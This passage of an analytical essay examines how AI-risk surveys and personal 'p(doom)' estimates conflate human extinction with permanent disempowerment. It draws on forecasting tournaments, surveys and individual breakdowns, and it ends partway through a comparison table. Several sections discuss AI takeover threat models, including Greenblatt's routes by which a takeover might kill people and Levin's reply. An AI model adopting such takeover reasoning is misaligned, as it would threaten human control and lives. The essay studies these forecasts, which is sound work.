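Karger suspects that many people don't really know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000 when they want to say that something is unlikely. The examples may have taught them the difference, but they may also have suggested very small numbers. When the researchers removed the most improbable examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger wasn't sure whether they had misjudged the risk or had picked that number because it was the closest they could get to saying the risk was tiny.

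Examples can also push estimates up. In the interview, Karger asked the host for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and the host guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the odds for lightning, the host changed this to about 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. This is only one person answering one question, but it shows how a comparison can correct an estimate that is too low.

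Public estimates vary a lot even without examples. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that people in the United States gave a median of around 15% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The public's median for almost the same event has ranged from 15% to 1 in 30 million, depending on who asked and how.

Katja Grace doubts that the AI Impacts results have a problem on this scale. She argues that people with tiny probabilities in mind would not answer 5%, and that, as far as she knows, only this one experiment has found the effect. If comparisons with other rare events usually had such an effect, people who had thought hard about AI risk should have come across some of these comparisons and lowered their estimates. But in the AI Impacts survey, those people gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's.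 Grace also questions whether people's answers are any more reliable after they see examples than before.

These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers' 5% means something like 1 in 12 million. They are weaker reasons to doubt a smaller effect, which Grace and colleagues accept is possible. People who think a lot about AI risk may do so because they already found it likely, so their high estimates don't show how the examples would affect a typical researcher. Karger had not tried the examples on experts when he gave the interview.

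The experiment was about extinction, and nobody knows whether estimates of disempowerment would fall as far. They might fall less, because the obvious comparisons for disempowerment are conquests, coups and colonial rule, which have happened to many peoples. Human extinction has never happened, and it is natural to compare it with lightning strikes and other freak accidents. If examples reduced estimates of extinction much more than estimates of disempowerment, the same respondents could put most of their combined probability on extinction without examples and almost none of it with them.

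### A test of the combined wording

An experiment on the actual phrase would be simple to add to the next AI Impacts survey. It could divide respondents at random into four groups, with the same cause, time limit and answer format for everyone:

1. The first group estimates the probability of human extinction.
2. The second estimates the probability that humans survive but suffer disempowerment about as permanent and severe as extinction.
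3. The third answers the combined question as it stands.
4. The fourth answers the combined question, and then says how much of that probability is for extinction.

The comparison should use means, since medians don't add up. The table gives some invented results and the explanation that each would favour.

| Extinction alone | Disempowerment alone | Combined | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
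| 6% | 10% | 16% | People add up the two outcomes |
| 8% | 13% | 16% | Separate questions raise the total |
| 15% | 10% | 16% | People who see both mostly consider extinction |
| 4% | 7% | 16% | Each outcome makes the other seem more likely |

Only the fourth group would show how individuals divide their probability between the two outcomes. But people with no clear opinion may say "half", in line with Fox and Clemen's finding about equal shares. A combined answer of 16% would then seem to contain 8% for extinction, whatever people believed. The separate questions may instead make both outcomes look too likely. If both methods gave similar results despite these problems, the findings would be fairly convincing.

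In 2023, 2,637 people answered some version of the combined question. The same number of respondents would allow about 660 in each group. If answers varied as much as they did in 2023, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.5 points between two groups. A gap between the combined mean and the sum of the separate means would need to be about 4.3 points to have the same chance of being detected. A smaller unpacking effect, such as the 2.5 points in the earlier example, would probably go undetected in one survey, and researchers would have to pool several years of results to find it.

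Respondents should also say what they had pictured. It would be best to ask an open question first, such as "What happens to people in the future you thought most likely to count?", because a list of scenarios could suggest ones they hadn't considered. Someone who doesn't know which group each respondent was in could then sort the descriptions by whether anyone survives. If people in the third group rarely described survivors, that would suggest they had overlooked disempowerment, even if the averages looked consistent. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people explain how they understand them as they answer, and could use those sessions to find out whether the second group's wording makes sense to people.

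The extra question for the fourth group would take very little time. Sinibaldi (2026), in *Time to Complete a Decomposed Versus a Condensed Survey Question*, randomly gave 2,000 American parents either one grid about their children's school meals or two simpler questions. The two questions took 11.8 seconds on average and the grid took 12.8. The saving came from parents whose children ate no school meals, because they never saw the second question. For the others, splitting the question added about 1.5 seconds. Here, anyone who answers 0% to the combined question could also skip the extra question, since they would have nothing to divide.

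## Surveys and forecasts that ask about extinction alone

The best-known estimates of extinction alone come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger's survey of the public accompanied the tournament. The institute's follow-up study asked the same people about both extinction and harms that people would survive, but neither it nor the tournament produced a probability for permanent disempowerment.

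### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the next year or two. Participants made their own forecasts and explained their reasons, then revised both in teams. Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so the institute rewarded participants who correctly predicted what others would forecast.

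The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" as AI killing everyone or reducing the population below 5,000. The EA Forum pollster's scenario, in which a thousand people survive in a space station, would therefore count as extinction.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published these median forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

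| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' median for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', while their median for catastrophe is less than six times as high. In percentage points, the gap is larger for catastrophe (9.9 points) than for extinction (2.6 points).

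Extinction makes up more of the risk at longer horizons. The superforecasters' median for extinction is 1% of their median for catastrophe by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. For the experts, the fraction rises from 6% to 25%. These fractions are rough, but they suggest that extinction's share of a combined answer would also depend on the question's time limit.

A catastrophe in this sense is a poor substitute for disempowerment. The definition includes an AI-designed plague that kills a billion people, even if governments stay in charge and society recovers, but excludes a bloodless AI takeover, however long it lasts. Someone who was sure that AI would take over and treat people kindly could consistently answer 0% to both questions.

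Many of the reasons participants gave for low forecasts apply only to extinction. One was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would gain little for the effort of killing them. Another was that AI systems might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Either could be true in a world where humans have permanently lost power, and the second resembles Nesov's thriving solar system. Other reasons would lower forecasts of both outcomes, such as the argument that people will refuse to let AI run critical systems because it is dangerous. Some participants replied that people will hand over those systems anyway because AI will run them much more efficiently, which is how gradual disempowerment begins.

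The forecasts for extinction also changed more than the forecasts for catastrophe when the institute looked only at the participants who had best predicted other people's answers. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Their median for catastrophe was 1.82%, only slightly below the overall 2.13%. It is unclear whether people who are good at predicting their colleagues' answers are also good at predicting the next 80 years. The superforecasters were better mainly at predicting one another, perhaps because many had discussed forecasts together for years.

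Hadshar and the institute also report that when respondents were told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, estimates of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. Wording may explain part of the increase, because the later question, as quoted, does not limit "human extinction" to extinction caused by AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts.

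The experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. One reader suggested that people who volunteer for months of debate about human extinction are probably more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues. This could make the experts' estimates higher than those of AI researchers in general.

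One aim of the tournament was to see whether short-term accuracy is linked to particular long-term forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

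Hadshar and the institute also compared the tournament with other forecasts, and again mixed extinction with other outcomes. Their rows for extinction include Carlsmith's 5% and Ord's 10%, but both are estimates of existential catastrophe, which people could survive. They warn in footnotes that definitions differ and that Ord's is broader, but a reader who looks only at the table would take both figures for estimates of extinction.

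The same comparison includes two forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. At the time, the forecasts were 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 10%. Extinction was almost half of the larger risk, a much higher fraction than in the tournament. Extinction is a particular problem for platforms like this because someone who wrongly predicts that it won't happen will never lose any points. After disempowerment, people would still be alive to judge the forecasts, though they might disagree about the answer.

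### Sceptics and concerned experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the institute ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

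The main forecast was about "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's. It would include a future in which only a few thousand people survived as captives, but not one in which several billion lived comfortably under an AI guardian, provided their economy stayed above the threshold. The sceptics did not impose this limit. Josh Rosenberg wrote in an EA Forum comment that the institute considered various definitions and got agreement from some key concerned people.

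By the end of the project, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans do not immediately go extinct, which this participant now put at 10%. For example, the AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might preserve humans to trade with distant aliens. The participant did not seem to have become more hopeful about keeping AI under control. If AI Impacts had asked this person the combined question before and after the project, both answers might have been about 65%.

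At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked everyone about a wider range of outcomes. All of them involved "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. One outcome, low well-being, meant that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10, while at least half of the 2023 population remained. The median country's score was about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

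| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Population falls by more than half by 2100, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Low well-being by 2100, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
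| Low well-being by 2100, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| **Any of these before 2100** | **35%** | **7.6%** |
| Any of these from 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of these from 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| **None of these in the next 1,000 years** | **60%** | **70%** |

Nearly all of the disagreement about what happens before 2100 is about extinction. The medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5% for the concerned group and 0.06% for the sceptics. The medians for the three outcomes that people survive add up to 8% for the concerned group and 7.5% for the sceptics. These sums are rough, since the concerned group's six medians add up to 23.5% but its median for all six outcomes together was 35%. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about a world of miserable survivors, and the institute's example of how people might misuse AI was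 a global surveillance state.

When the outcome was broadened further, from existential catastrophe by 2100 to the whole set of bad outcomes by 2100, the disagreement shrank as a ratio but grew in percentage points. The concerned group's final median fell from more than 160 times the sceptics' to less than five times, while the gap grew from about 20 to 27 percentage points. The gap narrowed on both measures only when the period was extended to a thousand years, over which the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The concerned group expects trouble mostly this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

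None of the outcomes in the table requires humans to lose control. If AI systems held all the power and people were very happy with their lives, that future would belong in a separate category for high well-being, to which the concerned group gave 38% and the sceptics 13.5%. A miserable surveillance state in 2100 might fall by 2150, so it would not necessarily be permanent disempowerment.

The only question about power asked participants for the year by which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen. The typical member of each group therefore expects humans to lose their dominant position eventually. Sceptics attributed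 the delay to important tasks that AI would still be unable to do and to slow progress in robotics.

The concerned group's answers imply a large probability of displacement without extinction. Someone who held both of the group's median views would think displacement by 2045 at least 50% likely and existential catastrophe by 2100 20% likely. Even if every such catastrophe came after displacement, there would still be at least a 30% chance that humans are no longer in charge but have neither died out nor permanently collapsed by 2100.

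It would be wrong to call the whole 30% permanent and severe disempowerment, because the question did not require that the change be permanent or that nobody had agreed to it, and some participants did not see it as a bad outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover may likewise not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

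Some of the sceptics' comments also show that a person can doubt extinction without expecting humans to stay in control. One sceptic, called Flint in the report, asked why an AI system would bother to kill people who were irrelevant to it, and added, "Why not assume subjugation or even uneven cooperation?" Someone who expected subjugation could reasonably give a low probability for extinction alone and a high one for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

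The study has only 11 people on each side, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. It is still more useful here than the tournament, because the same people estimated extinction and several other harms over the same period.

### Questions about "catastrophic risks" and harm

More recent surveys are often vaguer about the outcome than the tournament or the AI Impacts survey was. The title of Field's survey of AI experts mentions existential risk and p(doom), but none of the nine statements that respondents rated before and after reading a short text involved estimating the probability of either. For example, 77% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of respondents agreed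 with both. The two views are consistent, since someone may think that the public exaggerates a danger and still want researchers to take it seriously.

Neither statement distinguishes mass death from a loss of control. The statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" is more relevant to disempowerment, and 35% agreed with it. But someone could disagree without expecting a permanent loss of power, because people might fail to turn off one dangerous system and still run the world. Field emailed 1,090 people, received 111 responses, and recruited most of the safety researchers among the respondents through a single fellowship, so the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

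*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in Digital Journal in November 2026, reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, and a researcher might hold it because of a 10% chance that everyone dies, a 10% chance of permanent AI rule, or a near certainty of mass unemployment.

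Public polls have the same limitation, and they usually measure how many people hold an opinion rather than how probable they think an outcome is. CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. "Harm people" could mean anything from a fatal accident to human extinction.

A Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025 did separate the two ideas. News reports gave 53% for AI destroying humanity and 63% for a loss of control. If the same people answered both questions, the share who chose only loss of control could be anywhere from 10% to 47%, depending on how many chose both. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore gives only the lowest possible share. The poll figures also don't show how many people expect the loss of control to be permanent.

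### Why subtraction gives the wrong answer

Subtracting one survey's extinction estimate from another survey's combined estimate does not give a reliable probability of disempowerment, because the result depends on whose extinction estimate is used. AI Impacts' combined question with a 100-year limit had a median of 5%. Subtracting the tournament experts' 3% for extinction leaves 2% for disempowerment, and subtracting the superforecasters' 0.38% leaves 4.6%. Subtracting the concerned group's 12%, which covers only intentional extinction and so only part of their extinction risk, gives −7%, which is impossible for a probability.

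The last result is impossible, and the others are no more reliable, because the estimates came from different people. The tournament's experts may well have been more worried than ordinary AI researchers. For example, the AI Impacts respondents might put extinction at 1% and disempowerment at 4%, while the tournament experts might put them at 3% and 9%. If so, subtracting the experts' 3% for extinction from the researchers' combined 5% gives 2%, which is half the researchers' estimate for disempowerment and less than a quarter of the experts' estimate.

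The surveys also differ in timing and in the period they cover. The tournament's forecasts closed in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and AI Impacts ran its survey a year later. The combined estimate covers the 100 years from 2023 to 2123, which is 23 years beyond the tournament's forecasts for 2100. Those years could matter a lot for anyone who expects the danger to grow slowly, as many of the sceptics did.

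The causes and outcomes also differ. AI Impacts asked about any future AI advances, while the wider outcomes in the study of sceptics and concerned experts involved only "powerful AI". The tournament's definition of extinction allowed for fewer than 5,000 survivors, some of whom AI Impacts' respondents might have counted as disempowered. Tournament participants also had months to think and could read other people's arguments, whereas the entire AI Impacts survey took about 16 minutes.

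Subtracting one estimate from another works when the same person gives both for the same period, using the same definitions. The participant who went from 65% to 55% came close to doing this, and separately estimated a 10% chance of a takeover without extinction.

The comparison suggests that extinction's share of a combined estimate may vary between respondents. The institute's sceptics attributed almost all of the risk before 2100 to harms that humans survive. The concerned group attributed about two thirds of it to extinction, judging by the sums of the medians. If AI researchers are divided in a similar way, low answers to the combined question may consist mostly of disempowerment, and high answers mostly of extinction.

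The mean can misrepresent the typical respondent. Suppose nine researchers each put the combined risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, with extinction accounting for 0.5 points, and a tenth puts it at 80%, with extinction accounting for 60 points. The mean combined answer is 12.5%, and extinction makes up just over half of it, even though nine of the ten researchers think humans would survive most of these disasters.

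## Personal estimates, combined and broken down

A few people who work on AI risk have published the breakdown that the surveys lack, with separate probabilities for loss of control, mass death and other lasting damage. Their figures are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe, but they show that one person can honestly give many different numbers for p(doom).

### Four numbers from Paul Christiano

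Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before heading the Alignment Research Center, a research group. In 2023 he quoted some probabilities on a podcast, saw people misinterpret them, and posted a fuller list. Any of these four could pass for his p(doom):

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die, from any cause, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
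| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano defined "powerful" AI as AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. His takeover figure combines 15% for takeover by systems that humans build with 7% for takeover by smarter systems that AI builds later. He counted a world as taken over if AI systems govern it and humans failed to make those systems share human values or care much about helping humans. This includes worlds where humans handed over power as well as those where AI seized it. He thought such a future might not be terrible, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average.

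Christiano's 20% estimate for most humans dying consists of 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. To get 46%, he added the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as humanity driving itself crazy or creating a dystopia that nobody can end. He did not add the 11% separately because it is already part of the 22%.

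The figures are easier to compare after sorting the futures into groups that don't overlap:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% |
| AI does not take over, but most humans die | 9% |
| Neither happens, but humanity ruins its future some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The first two rows add up to the 22% for takeover, and the first four add up to 46%. A journalist could cite Christiano's post to report his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, and the highest of these figures is more than four times the lowest.

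None of the four is a probability of extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so a plague that killed five billion people and left three billion alive would count. His figures imply at most a 20% chance of extinction within those ten years, and the chance could be much lower. However, when he added up the 46%, he labelled the 9% "additional extinction probability". He later told a reader that this was imprecise, and that he thought the probabilities of extinction and of most humans dying were close but wasn't sure.

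These numbers don't show for certain how he would have answered the AI Impacts question. His answer would be 31% if every takeover counts as disempowerment and the 9% counts as extinction, and higher if some of the dystopias also count. It would be at most 20% if only the cases where most people die are severe enough.

Christiano also left out some of the overlaps, such as how the 11% for deaths from takeover divides between AI systems built by humans and those built later by AI. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* collects readers' attempts to draw his list as a diagram, with a warning that some of the flows between outcomes are probably guesses.

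Christiano told readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", because he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. The difference between his 20% and his 22% is therefore meaningless, but the difference between 11% and 46% is too large to be explained by this day-to-day variation. He also thought only the 15% had much to do with his actual work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

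Christiano's 15% estimate was based on the assumption that people would try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he put the chance of a takeover by human-built systems at about 50%. Quoting the 50% figure without that condition would more than triple his estimate.

One commenter replied with another breakdown: 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of any kind and 15–20% for everyone dying. The extinction figure was lower because the commenter imagined many humans living reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers. The commenter also assigned 33% to futures that don't fit any of the usual categories, an answer that most breakdowns and surveys asking for one percentage have no way to record.

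### How many people a takeover would kill

On Christiano's figures, an AI takeover has an even chance of killing most of humanity. Ryan Greenblatt gave similar-looking figures in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guessing that if AI took over, about 50% of living people would die "in expectation" and extinction would be about 25% likely.

"In expectation" means on average over all the ways a takeover might go, weighted by their probabilities. The expected share of people killed would be 50% if every takeover killed half of humanity, or if half of takeovers killed everybody and the rest killed nobody. The expected share doesn't determine the chance of extinction, which is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

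Greenblatt's definitions are unusually exact. If AI systems gain power through deals with humans and largely keep to the terms, that does not count as a takeover. Extinction means that every human has died within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It does not include humans making an informed choice to die out. People who agreed to become uploads count as alive, but people whom the AI has altered without their consent into someone extremely different count as dead. If AI systems rewired everyone's brain to approve of them, Greenblatt would call that extinction, but most survey respondents would probably call it disempowerment.

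Greenblatt considers three ways in which a takeover could kill people:

- **Industrial expansion.** AI-run industry might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. Greenblatt puts extinction by this route at 15%.
- **The takeover itself.** Killing people could make it easier to take power or to keep it. If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, this has a 5% chance of doing so.
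- **A wish to kill.** Training might leave AI systems with strange preferences about humans in particular, with a 4% chance of extinction.

The first figure is low because keeping humans alive would take so little time and so few resources. Greenblatt expects that protecting them would delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even slight concern for humans might therefore be enough. Greenblatt thinks such concern is about 85% likely. AI systems might have it themselves, or other powerful beings, such as aliens they meet, might offer them something in return for keeping humans alive. But he sees about a 20% chance that slight concern would fail anyway, for instance because rival AI systems are racing one another and any that delayed would fall behind. That leaves a roughly 70% chance (85% × 80%)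 that slight concern exists and is sufficient. He then adjusts for AI systems that care much more and for ones that don't want to expand quickly.

The three figures for extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die:

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and the result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of AI systems caring even a little about humans at only 10–15%. This reader argued that if developers had managed to instil real concern for humans, there would probably have been no takeover. With that change, industrial expansion would kill everyone in most takeovers, and the chance of extinction would more than triple. People who agree about the risk of takeover can therefore disagree enormously about the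 risk of extinction, because they make different guesses about the motives of future AI systems.

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt with a higher estimate of deaths. He expects a superintelligent AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that humans would fight back if the oceans began to boil, and an AI system would then have to kill the survivors to be safe. Defences such as armies, hospitals and power grids also tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a moderate share. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the downsides of keeping humans alive as rationally as Greenblatt assumes.

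Levin's probabilities are 29% for extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, 8% for an AI that kills between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% for one that kills fewer than 1%. He puts expected deaths given a takeover at around 89%. He seems to count only the first two outcomes as takeovers and to assume that half of people die in the second, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89%. If so, the figure leaves out bloodless takeovers, which would lower the average. The 29% also combines extinction with disempowerment on a small scale, because the people in the zoo are disempowered but not extinct.

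### From takeover to extinction

A reader asked Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris gave about 35% for an AI takeover in that period and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying the two estimates gives:

35% × 25% ≈ 9%

Shlegeris's 9% is for a takeover within ten years followed by human extinction up to 300 years later, not for extinction within ten years. It omits extinction without a takeover and extinction after a later takeover. The remaining 26 percentage points are for takeovers that some humans survive. If he counted all of those as permanent and severe disempowerment, about a quarter of his combined estimate would be for extinction.

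The multiplication works for Shlegeris because he considers takeover the main danger. It starts from loss of control, so it would miss more than half of the risk estimated by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who has put the chance of extinction over about 25 years at 85%. Critch attributes 35 points of that to losing control of AI, and the other 50 to an economy that no longer needs people and gradually stops supporting them, with no single event in which control is lost.

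Vladimir Nesov, who would count a thriving humanity confined to its own solar system as disempowered, gives about 90% for disempowerment and 30% for extinction. These add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. If the 90% includes every case of extinction, he puts the chance that humans survive but are disempowered at about 60%. He is far more pessimistic than Shlegeris about who will run the universe, but he still thinks humanity will probably avoid extinction.

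At the low end, a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the chance of AI "killing or disempowering everyone" at 2.6%. The reviewer doesn't give separate figures for extinction and disempowerment, but neither can exceed 2.6%. By contrast, if Nesov had published only his combined 90%, readers would not know whether he thought extinction was nearly certain or nearly impossible.

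### What the entries in p(doom) lists mean

Most people meet such estimates in lists of names and percentages, such as those published by Wikipedia and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* describes p(doom) as the probability of "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" and adds that it usually refers to AI taking over. Other scenarios that may count are an AI-made biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war caused by AI. PauseAI warns that the people listed use different definitions and often give no time limit, but readers will compare the percentages anyway.

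Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, appears in Axios' list with 10–20%, but his own statements vary more than that. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying there is a "10% chance these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". It also quotes an April 2024 answer in which he put the risk "of the existential threat" at more than 50%. The first statement is about extinction by a deadline, while the second has no deadline and may include futures that people survive. Axios' range is closer to the first, but a list could also cite Hinton for "over 50%". He told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

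Wikipedia and Axios both list Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance things go "really, really badly", which matches the upper figure. That could mean extinction, but also a permanent dictatorship or a war that kills a billion people.

One version of PauseAI's list has a note that the figure for Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, "Specifically means AI takeover". Another version has the entry without the note, so its readers could easily mistake Buterin's number for a probability of extinction.

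Some entries are comparisons instead of numbers. PauseAI's list gives the estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, as "less likely than an asteroid", while Axios quotes him as calling p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Both express disbelief, but the asteroid comparison sets a much lower limit, since a nuclear war this century is much more likely than a large asteroid impact. The same Axios article includes a chart in which experts put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That is close to the 20% Axios gives for Elon Musk, but catastrophic harm need not involve extinction or permanent disempowerment.

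A list can avoid most of these problems by recording what each person was asked. AI Impacts keeps one that gives the outcome and year for every estimate:

| Person | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | 10% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Humanity does not both survive and stay in charge, if something smarter than humans appears this century | 20% |
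| Nate Soares, 2021 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI that plans | 77% |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | More than 10% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022 | AGI kills "literally everyone" | About 100% |

Ord's two figures come from the same year and need not conflict. The second, 20%, assumes that something smarter than humans appears. If Ord gave that an even chance, it would contribute 10 percentage points to the overall risk. The second figure also answers something very close to a combined question, because humanity must avoid both extinction and disempowerment to remain alive and in charge. A list with a single column would have to choose between 10% and 20%, and Ord would look twice as worried with the second. Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates can be compared directly, because Soares was commenting on Carlsmith's report and used the same outcome and date. Yudkowsky's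 entry is the only one in the table that is purely about extinction.

### The statements of September 2026

These distinctions reached a much larger audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon gave no probability and was describing what other people believe could happen. He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press. If that is right, their published estimates may be too low.

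Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put his own probability at ">10% within the next decade", which most naturally means a chance of more than 10% that AI kills every human by about 2036. Read that way, it is an estimate of extinction alone, and a very high one. AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100.

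Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. The words in brackets include outcomes other than extinction, as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" does in the AI Impacts question, but they are broader because they don't specify what kind of outcome is similarly bad. Marks gave no number either.

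The next day, Christiano (2026) explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* why he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. He warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and in a footnote put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He expected humans to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" in that case.

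Christiano's outcome is much closer to permanent disempowerment than to extinction. "Irreversible" means that the loss is permanent, "catastrophic" suggests that it is severe, and mass death is a possible consequence for which he gave no probability. His 2023 figures implied that about half of takeovers would kill most people. He has not said that he still thinks this, but if he does, 7 or 8 points of his 15% would be for most people dying.

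He also expects the danger much sooner than he did in 2023, when he gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at some point before human mental work was basically obsolete. In 2026 he gave the same chance to losing control within three years.

Later that month, the nonprofit Palisade Research collected video statements from current and former employees of AI companies. In one of them, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters paraphrased the estimate and reported no time limit, so Nanda's estimate for the next ten years could be much lower than Hubinger's.

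Christiano gave further estimates in November. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces an interview in which Christiano saw a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

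Christiano's estimate may have more than doubled from 4% in two months, as the headline's "about 10%" suggests, but his words are also consistent with no change. Since 4% is four times 1%, and 10% is only two and a half times 4%, someone who thinks in multiples could describe a 4% risk as "more like" 10% than 1%. He also spoke of loss of control in September and takeover in November, which he may not consider quite the same event.

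### How the coverage merged the claims

It did not help that so many of the figures were near 10%:

| Source of the figure | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | About 100 years |
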